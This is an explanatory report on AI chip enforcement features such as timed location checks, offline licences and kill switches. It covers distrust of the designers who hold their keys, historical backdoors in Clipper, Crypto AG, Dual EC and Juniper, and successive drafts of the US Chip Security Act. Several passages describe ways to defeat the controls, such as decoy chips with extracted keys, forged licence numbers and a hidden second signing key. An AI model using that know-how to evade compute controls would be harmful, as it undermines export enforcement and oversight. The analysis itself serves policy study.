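# Backdoor Fears and Distrust of the Designers of AI Chip Enforcement Features

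## What enforcement features in AI chips do and why their designer matters

AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, contract factories make them, mainly in Taiwan, and data centres install them by the thousand. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, has a small budget and relies largely on paperwork and occasional visits. Smugglers have evaded both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China.

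An enforcement feature in an AI chip is hardware, software or firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's own controllers) that checks or limits where the chip is used, who uses it or how. The debate is mostly about two kinds. Location verification checks where a chip is, by signal timing, physical inspection or the owner's certification. Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless its owner loads a fresh signed licence, which can be done without a network connection. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool. Avellar and Grunewald, among others, think such checks could one day also be used to monitor agreements between states to limit AI.

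The main objection is that whoever designs the feature, or holds its keys, may gain power over everyone who uses the chip. That power could come through a backdoor, which is a way into a device, unknown to its user, that gives someone else access or control. It could also come through a declared control, which is a power, disclosed to the user, to monitor or disable a device. A kill switch, which lets someone other than the user disable a device remotely, can be either, depending on whether the user has been told about it.

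### How a chip proves its identity and checks its firmware

These enforcement features rely on digital signatures. The signer has two linked numbers, one secret and one public, and uses the secret one to sign messages. Anyone with the public number can check a signature but cannot create one. Below, "signing key" means the secret number that lets its holder issue licences or firmware that a chip will accept.

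Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips has a unique secret key fused into the silicon. To check a chip's identity, a server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server verifies the signature. A chain of certificates shows the server that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia says that the chain for the switch tray, a component of its server racks, starts with a root certificate that the company keeps, followed by a second certificate and then one for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices. Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the external security chips in its equipment (Nvidia 2025).

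Besides signing a random number, a chip can sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running. This is called remote attestation.

Chips also use signatures to control which firmware may run. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of Nvidia chips. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it, and that piece then checks and starts the main firmware. The security processor is the chip's root of trust, the part that holds its keys and checks all other code. Users must take this part on trust. Chips of this kind also keep a version counter that only goes up, so an owner cannot go back to older firmware with known flaws.

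Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) concede in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that a machine which has passed its start-up checks has still "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors". They offer attestation as the remedy, but it is only a partial one. Attestation can assure a user that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia signed, but it cannot show that the firmware is harmless. Nvidia wrote that firmware and also vouches for the key behind the attestation.

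### The timed location check

Timing adds a stopwatch to the identity test. A server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, turns this into a simple bound:

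D = 200 × T

Here T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. Suppose the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent its challenge. The signal averaged at most 1 millisecond each way, so if it travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 200 km from the server. Any time the chip spent computing its signature makes the true distance shorter. A cheat might instead use a radio link, where signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The cautious bound for the same reply is therefore 300 km, since no signal can travel faster than light.

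Someone who wants to hide a chip's location can delay its reply by holding it back or routing it indirectly, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show whether the chip is far away or nearby on a congested line. Delays on real networks are erratic enough for this to matter. In the data that IAPS used, round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds and those between Seoul and Bratislava about 349, although Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul.

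The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, if the chip answers quickly enough to a server far enough from the border, but it cannot show that a chip is in China. The Chinese port of Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Seoul rules out Qingdao at either speed, but a 6-millisecond reply does not.

IAPS judged from some trials with real network times that the vacuum limit might fail honest chips close to the server in more than half of cases. If regulators relax the limit to allow for ordinary internet congestion, a cheat can exploit the extra time by leasing a private fibre line, which avoids congestion but cannot remove the travel time of light. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed checks are affordable and would produce useful leads for investigators,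 but that their shortcomings, such as getting no response from a chip in a crate, have had too little attention.

The stopwatch also depends on the identity test. If someone extracts the secret key from a chip, a decoy with that key can reply from Malaysia while the chip works elsewhere. Nvidia says in its white paper that its protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, they identified the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from two. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, the 29-millisecond difference would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel list consistent running time among the requirements still to meet.

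### The offline licence

Unlike a location check, which leaves the response to people, offline licensing builds the response into the chip. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed this under the name "operating licenses" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wanted every high-performance data-centre chip to have a security module that would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. They compared this to the product key that unlocks commercial software.

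Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number of its own and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it. The chip then goes through four steps:

1. At start-up it looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's name, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
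2. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
3. It works normally and counts the allowance down.
4. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical rate for such chips. Owners could request licences by email and carry them to machines with no internet connection. Petrie judged from public documents that Nvidia's H100, then its leading chip, already had most of the necessary hardware, and guessed that a robust version of the firmware would take six months to write. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sturdier successor for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorisation, because a skilled physical attack on a single weak point might defeat the firmware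 version.

The scheme works as a kill switch because the issuer can decline to sign a chip's next licence. The chip then stops when it has used up the licences it already holds, without anyone sending it an order.

### Who can do what

Several parties have a hand in such a system, and their powers differ a good deal.

- The chip designer writes and signs the firmware, decides whose certificates count, and can change the rules on every chip that takes an update.
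- The factory makes the circuits, and certification of individual devices takes place at the manufacturing site. A dishonest one could insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture, or certify a counterfeit as genuine. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the defences and found that no single technique gives enough protection.
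- The holder of the licence-signing key decides which chips keep working. This key gives no access to the data on them.
- Whoever runs the timing servers could falsify the results. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the servers moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS should run them, to avoid conflicts of interest.
- A government can give orders to any of these parties that fall under its law. American law reaches Nvidia directly, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that it also reaches foreign resellers, because US export rules follow the goods.
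- An intruder who steals a key gets the powers that go with it. A stolen licence key would let smugglers license their own chips. A stolen firmware key would let the thief pass off altered firmware as genuine, and Petrie notes that an insider at the manufacturer could do the same.

The key that signs firmware gives its holder more control over a chip than the key that signs licences. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the designer's signature protects it from changes. The designer could therefore issue firmware that recognises a different regulator, or none. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That would stop any one regulator from cutting off a country's chips alone, but the designer could still replace the firmware that counts the signatures, using only its own signature.

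Licensing also takes away an owner's simplest defence, refusing an update. CNAS considers it a benefit that users would have to install repaired firmware. A wary buyer might object, because the version its experts examined may no longer run a few months later. This complicates two possible remedies, reproducible builds and joint audits. A reproducible build lets anyone compile published source code into exactly the program that is installed. In a joint audit, experts from states that do not trust each other inspect a design and finished devices. Auditors would have to repeat at least part of the work for every release.

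### Four different fears

People who distrust enforcement features often treat several separate worries as one, but evidence that would settle one worry may be irrelevant to the others.

The most familiar fear is a secret backdoor, which might sit in the firmware, in the circuits or in the way the factory generates keys. The CNAS report answers that governing chips in this way does not require backdoors. That is a fair claim about what the design needs, but it cannot settle what a particular chip contains. A second CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, which guards the software on iPhones, with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device that had government access built in. The contrast is sound, but a foreign buyer may have no easy way to tell which kind a sealed chip is.

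A government can abuse a declared control without any hidden feature. The chip could work exactly as its manual describes while the government withholds licences because of a tariff dispute instead of smuggling. Aarne, Fist and Withers remark that once the features are compulsory, regulators need not use them immediately and could respond quickly to new threats later. That flexibility is useful to regulators, but it leaves buyers guessing at uses that nobody has yet decided on. Taking the chip apart would only confirm that the control is there. Legal limits on the issuer and the number of signatures a licence needs matter much more than such an inspection.

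A third party could also capture the control, most obviously by stealing the firmware key. An attacker might also exploit Petrie's licence counter, which makes the chip reject any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. A forged licence with the highest possible number would make the chip refuse every genuine licence afterwards. If the count is stored in one-way fuses, which Petrie considers the more secure option, nobody could reset it. The attacker would need both the licence key and access to the victim's servers.

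Leakage of information about the user looks like the mildest of the four. A timed check usually places a chip only to within a country, and it carries no data about the work the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes letting the chip delay its replies so that the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. But the best defence against cheating makes the location more precise. IAPS recommends many servers close to sensitive areas and expects that these might locate chips down to the individual data centre. It also lists finding large clusters, a sign that someone is training an AI model, as a possible use. Licence applications could reveal still more, since Petrie would allow regulators to ask for the owner, purpose and location.

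### When one rival builds the chips for both

Under export controls, the seller does not need the buyer to trust an enforcement feature, and a customer who dislikes it can go without the chip. But an agreement between rival states requires both to consent, and one side currently controls nearly all of the production. CNAS notes that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would need to coordinate to put these mechanisms into every such chip. A Chinese negotiator could see that concentration of control as a reason to refuse an agreement.

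A state that did not build the chips would have reason to fear that the builder might shut them down in a crisis, which could take away much of the country's computing capacity within weeks. The builder might also exempt itself by signing unrestricted firmware for its own data centres while everyone else's chips stayed restricted. An ordinary customer has little reason to care about that exemption, but it could make a treaty worthless to the other parties.

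Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. There, the builder has cause for suspicion too, because its rival's engineers would have physical access to the chips for years. IAPS puts treaty verification in its hardest class, where attackers spend heavily and do not mind being discovered, and where it thinks only provably secure hardware or software would be enough. The natural response is to make chips that resist opening, and Petrie mentions protection that would destroy the chip when someone tampers with it. But this also makes it harder for the other side's experts to inspect the chip for a backdoor.

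## How Clipper, Crypto AG and Dual EC gave governments access to encryption products

Buyers of encryption equipment had reason to distrust its designers long before AI chips existed. They could seldom examine a device fully, and they often bought it from a company whose government wanted to read their messages. The American government announced in advance that it would have access to communications encrypted with the Clipper chip. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and hid the weakness in its machines. Dual EC, a standard for generating random numbers, had a weakness that its designers could exploit. An unknown intruder later took over the same weakness in equipment made by the American company Juniper.

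Encryption products protect secrets, whereas an enforcement feature limits how an owner can use a chip, so none of these cases carries over whole.

### Clipper, a wiretap key announced in advance

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States, hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, that the police could still tap, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 as part of a voluntary programme (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993). Export controls also gave the government influence over the rest of the industry. American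 law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the government offered Clipper as strong encryption that they could export.

Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key and hands it over only under stated conditions. Each chip was made with its own serial number and permanent key. For every call, the two telephones established a new session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key, then combined the result with its serial number and a short checksum to form a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It encrypted the whole field with another key, which was the same in all Clipper chips and which the police would have. The chips had to exchange these fields before the conversation could begin.

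Police who had intercepted a call would open the field and read the serial number. They would then show their legal authorisation, normally a court order, to two escrow agents, each of which held half of that chip's permanent key. Both halves were needed to unlock the session key, which decrypted the call. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the agents as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury.

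Splitting the key between two agencies guarded against a single corrupt official but gave little protection against the government itself. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) pointed out that everyone in both agencies ultimately answered to the president, and that the Treasury could conduct wiretaps of its own. Foreigners had even less protection. The NSA told the council's committee that its access to the keys would be tied to "legitimate foreign intelligence targets", a category that could well include a foreign buyer. A chip licence that needed signatures from two American agencies would invite the same objection. Petrie's suggestion of having several regulators sign each licence would reassure a foreign buyer only if some of those regulators answered to other governments.

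Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a different weakness in 1994, using a sample card from the NSA. A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid access field. This was meant to stop people from using the strong cipher without the field that gave the police access. Blaze found that the validity check was so weak that a user could find, by trial and error, a field that other chips would accept but that was useless to the police. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

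NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued that June, conceded that users could defeat the access feature but said government researchers had known and accepted this. NIST stressed, correctly, that the technique exposed nobody's calls, as Blaze himself had written. The finding is therefore poor evidence that a declared control endangers the people subject to it, but better evidence that a control is hard to impose on someone who holds the device. NIST was also reassured by the delay the technique caused, which Blaze's draft put at 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a telephone call. But a smuggler who wanted to run an AI chip for months could wait much longer.

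Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze's attack, as he says himself. AT&T was the only company to release a full product based on it. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, but only some models contained the Clipper chip, and the model that offered only Clipper encryption went mainly to the government. Most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, as Blaze notes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

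Part of Clipper's problem was its price. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives an initial price of $26 for a programmed chip, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, while software was making encryption almost free. Buyers also had reasons to distrust it. The NSA had designed the cipher in secret and kept it classified. A few outside experts with security clearances examined the cipher and found no shortcut for breaking it, but they had little time and few resources. The database of keys would have grown with every sale and become a more attractive target for thieves. The government adopted the proposed standard even though almost all the public comments it had requested were hostile.

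Clipper had even less to offer abroad. From February 1994 the government allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries, but two American agencies still held the keys. The National Research Council thought foreign governments "highly unlikely" to buy equipment for secure communications when the United States had openly announced that it could listen in. It also criticized the administration for having no coherent approach to other countries. Walker (1994), testifying for the security company Trusted Information Systems, cited clear evidence that similar encryption products were available abroad and that foreign governments did not control their export in the same way. In November 1995 American officials drafted rules for escrowed software that would let foreign governments certify their own key holders if they had formal agreements with the United States. That would have met part of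 the objection, but the industry never adopted this form of key escrow either. By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed its export rules.

Buyers were told about Clipper's control and still did not accept it, but they could refuse it with little disadvantage. Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a warning against building controls into chips. The analogy is weakest on buyers' freedom to refuse, because a buyer of advanced AI chips has few other suppliers and a legislature could make the feature compulsory for all of them. The National Research Council saw a similar danger in Clipper. If enough people adopted it voluntarily, the infrastructure would be in place for a later government to ban all alternatives. Aarne, Fist and Withers list much the same possibility as an advantage of chip controls.

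### Crypto AG, a Swiss supplier owned by two spy agencies

For half a century, Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments from its base in neutral Switzerland. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the *Washington Post* in February 2020, revealed that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly owned the company. The *Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television had obtained a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history compiled by German officials. Neither agency would comment, but officials of both countries did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

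The arrangement at first resembled a private export control. In 1951 Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 for the lost sales. When electronic circuits began to replace mechanical gears in the 1960s, Hagelin needed outside help to keep up, and the NSA provided it. The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto AG released in 1967.

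Crypto AG's machines hid a message by mixing it with a long stream of characters that looked random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose stream seemed endless but repeated at intervals short enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines did not send out their keys, and the agencies still had to intercept each message, but the weakness could let them decode in seconds what might otherwise have taken months. Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest.

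In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, each paying half. The German broadcaster DW reports that their representatives signed the agreement in Munich. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

In 1981 Crypto AG's biggest customer was Saudi Arabia, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought its machines. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Tehran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, President Carter often asked how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest messages. The NSA's director at the time told Miller that the agency could answer about 85% of the time. The agencies also spied on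 allies, including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO by the 1980s, and the Germans were taken aback at how few allies the Americans would exempt.

Crypto AG's customers had some hints that its machines were rigged. Documents released in the 1970s showed Hagelin's correspondence with an NSA pioneer. In 1986 President Reagan spoke so precisely about Libyan messages that Iran grew more concerned, because it knew Libya used the same machines. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, though he had no idea that the equipment was rigged. The BND decided that the risk of exposure was too great and sold its share to the CIA, which continued the operation until it sold off the company's assets in 2018.

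The Crypto AG case is some of the strongest evidence on secret backdoors. A government weakened a commercial product, sold it to allies as well as enemies, and kept the secret for decades. Buying from a company in a neutral country did not protect customers. A buyer would have learned little from testing a sample if the company had supplied a secure version for the test. The case is not evidence that Nvidia has done anything similar, and such a secret might be harder to keep at Nvidia, which is far larger and has public shareholders. But Crypto AG also deceived most of its own staff. One engineer who worked there for 16 years told Miller of believing the work was good and then realising that "you cheated these clients".

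The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto AG's ties to the West and never bought from it. Their own ciphers were already strong, so they lost little by avoiding the company. But a state that turns down the leading AI chips today may give up a lot of computing power.

A government can also exploit a rigged cipher machine for longer than a hidden kill switch. The CIA could read the messages of Crypto AG's customers for decades because doing so left no trace that they could see. A kill switch would become obvious the first time anyone used it on a large scale, and buyers would then look for other suppliers. Its owner would therefore probably save it for a crisis, when one use might be enough, so years of normal operation would be weak evidence that a chip has no kill switch. A hidden location tracker would be more like a rigged cipher machine, since it could report for years without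 visibly affecting the chip's work.

### Dual EC and the replaced constant at Juniper

Crypto AG's customers could not read the design of their machines. Dual EC's design was public, which did not prevent the problem.

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. They usually start from a small amount of true randomness and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator. This program stores a secret number, called its state, and computes a long series of outputs from it. Software sends some of these outputs openly when it sets up a connection and uses others as secret keys. The generator is safe only if nobody can work out the state from the outputs sent openly.

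The standard for Dual EC fixes two constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which one can "multiply" a point by an ordinary number. The multiplication is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible. If the state is *s*, the generator multiplies Q by *s* to get its output and multiplies P by *s* to get its next state. Suppose, though, that the person who chose the constants knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. That person can multiply an output by *d*:

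*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

Dual EC generates random numbers using two fixed points on an elliptic curve. One point is always the other multiplied by some number *d*, so the generator's safety depends on whether anyone knows *d*. To find *d* from the two points, an outsider would have to solve the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography in general depends. The generator discards a small part of each output, but an attacker can recover it by trying all the possibilities. An attacker who knows *d* can then multiply the point that produced the output by *d* to get the generator's next state, and from there predict every later output, including those used as secret keys.

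The NSA supplied the constants for the Dual EC random number generator, including one called Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces NIST's handling of Q through emails and drafts that later became public. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knows that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that Q could be generated in another way, which would have made the private key much harder for the designers to know, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he could not discuss it publicly. Kelsey did not see why this mattered at the time. In notes on a draft, he had asked for someone from the NSA, among others, to check the mathematics because it was beyond his competence.

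International review also failed to keep Dual EC out of a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are the standards bodies of more than 160 countries, had a draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the entire document and submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the NSA's constants. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006. A joint committee with members from many countries would therefore do little to make a chip design trustworthy if those members deferred to one agency on the difficult part.

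In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how whoever had generated Dual EC's constants could predict its output. NIST kept the standard, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers needed to do this or ever would. Users could in principle generate their own constants, but NIST recommended against it and would certify only products that used the official ones. Richard George, a former NSA official, has since given an innocent explanation. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. He also said that it was happy for others to use different constants, though that fits badly with the certification rule.

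In September 2013, newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. By that time, dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and one from RSA Security used it by default. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

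Nobody has published the NSA's value of *d*. To test whether the back door would work in practice, Bernstein and colleagues, with seven other researchers, replaced the constants in four software libraries with their own, for which they knew *d*. They then recorded encrypted web connections and tried to recover the generator's state. With 16 processors, this took less than three seconds for one version of RSA's library and about an hour for another. The experiment proves that the back door works for anyone who knows *d*. The documents and the NSA's refusal of the safer method make it very plausible that the agency kept its own *d*.

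The network equipment maker Juniper used a version of Dual EC in devices that encrypt traffic between a company's offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of firmware releases in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018). Juniper added the generator in 2008 with its own Q, and has never explained how it chose that Q. Its engineers meant to run the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the pattern, but a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The accredited laboratory that evaluated the product missed the error. The same release also lengthened a random number that the devices sent openly from 20 to 32 bytes, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs.

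In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in a built-in self-test so that the test would still pass. Juniper shipped the intruder's point in its official releases for more than three years. When the news about the NSA broke in 2013, Juniper assured customers that they were safe, partly because it used constants it had generated itself, although it was already shipping the intruder's. Juniper found the unauthorised code in December 2015. At first it only restored its old Q, and it promised to remove Dual EC only after press coverage. Nobody has publicly established who the intruder was.

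This is the closest of these precedents to a chip licence, because the regulator's public key in Petrie's firmware is a constant much like Q. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding an access mechanism to a program without one usually requires extensive changes, which someone may notice, whereas taking over an existing mechanism may require changing only a constant. A licensing feature would give an intruder at the chip designer such a mechanism to take over. The designer could then sign the altered firmware and send it out as a normal update, much as Juniper did.

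Replacing the regulator's key in a chip would be harder to hide, though. Juniper's customers noticed nothing because their equipment worked as before. Chips with a replaced key would begin to reject genuine licences, and with licences as short as the one in Petrie's example, owners would start complaining within a week or so. A careful intruder would instead add a second key alongside the regulator's. Honest owners' licences would still work, smugglers could issue their own, and the regulator might not find out for years.

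NIST could have removed Dual EC's backdoor risk by generating Q with a public method that left nobody likely to know *d*. A licensing scheme has no equivalent remedy because somebody must hold its secret key. Its designers can only choose the holders and divide the power among them. They can, however, let outsiders check which keys the firmware accepts. In Juniper's case, testing the devices' output could not have revealed the new constant, because the numbers looked just as random as before. Researchers found it by taking the firmware apart after Juniper's announcement gave them a reason to look.

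## The Chip Security Act in the United States, 2025–2026

The Chip Security Act is a bill that would make some check against smuggling a condition of exporting advanced American AI chips. Foreign buyers would have less choice than buyers had with the Clipper chip, which they could refuse. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version on 15 May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster and six other members (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the companion bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the legislation.

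The sponsors have since rewritten the text several times. They gave companies more time and more ways to comply and removed the passage that came closest to a kill switch, but none of the drafts from 2025 or June 2026 forbids kill switches.

### The smuggling cases behind the bill

The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to smuggling. A House committee on competition with China had concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used advanced Nvidia chips, and ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI* (2026) describes the bill as a response to that finding. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. Two criminal cases became public shortly before the House Foreign Affairs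 Committee voted on the bill in March 2026. One was the Super Micro indictment, which involved replica servers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A non-working replica with the right label can fool an inspector, but it would fail a check that requires the chip to sign a random number. In the other case, announced the day before the vote, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million.

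### From a location tracker to a choice of checks

The May 2025 bills required a "chip security mechanism" to verify the chip's location but left the method open. In the text published by the House Select Committee on China, the term means a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one.

A replacement draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), followed in July. It prints the old wording together with the new, so it preserves the May terms. In August, Huizenga proposed a tidied version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), as an addition to that year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. The latest detailed text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he revised on 28 June for the next defence bill.

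| | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checks compulsory within | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether smugglers have diverted it to a "destination of concern" | The same |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | A check that fails to rule out diversion | The same, if Commerce chooses to require reports |
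| Study of further mechanisms due within | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |

All the 2025 texts identify the chips by their export classification numbers, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The July and August drafts would let the Department of Commerce narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. The June amendment covers products "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a company could not escape the rule by selling a data-centre chip under another label. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It also exempts every chip inside the United States, which makes sense in an anti-smuggling law but would be a poor model for a treaty.

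The July draft introduced a list of acceptable mechanisms, which the June amendment keeps with some changes:

- Inspectors can carry out periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- A company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, can certify that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps them under continuous and secure control. The June text adds other organisations that Commerce considers reliable.
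- A trusted server can send a timed ping to the chip, using secure software or firmware.
- Commerce can accept any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the ping has to involve the chip. An owner could satisfy an audit rule without adding code to the chip, so there would be no new backdoor risk. But Commerce would decide which methods are acceptable, and the June amendment would let it set different rules for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to sign a certificate, while a Malaysian competitor had to accept pings. That would be a reasonable response to different smuggling risks, though the competitor might see it as a judgement on its nationality.

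Audits also have an obvious weakness. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the March text, that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

The move from verifying location to ruling out diversion matters because the later texts require showing only that a chip is outside China. A timed ping can do that, but it can seldom show exactly where the chip is. A "destination of concern" is a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Commerce Department names, so a buyer cannot be sure that its own country will stay off the list.

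The duty to report, by contrast, became broader. Under the 2025 texts, an exporter had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it. Under the March text, it would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Because a slow reply cannot confirm where a chip is, network congestion could lead an exporter to report an honest owner to BIS. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

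The June amendment also requires a study before the first rules. Commerce would start work as soon as the act became law and report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it meant to propose. Draft regulations would be due within 270 days and final ones within a year. Commerce could require only mechanisms consistent with its own recommendations, so a sceptical department could keep the first checks very light.

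### Whether the bill allows a kill switch

No version examined here in detail, from May 2025 to June 2026, requires chipmakers to build in remote disabling, but the May 2025 bills could have led to something close to it. They directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, as well as ways to verify what work a chip was doing. If Commerce found such a method appropriate, it had to make it compulsory within two years of finishing the study. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described this part of the bill as a possible route to "functionality throttling", or slowing a chip down, which in severe form would effectively disable the chip.

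The July draft removed both studies and added a clause under which nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. The August draft and the June amendment have nearly the same clause, which would plainly cover offline licensing.

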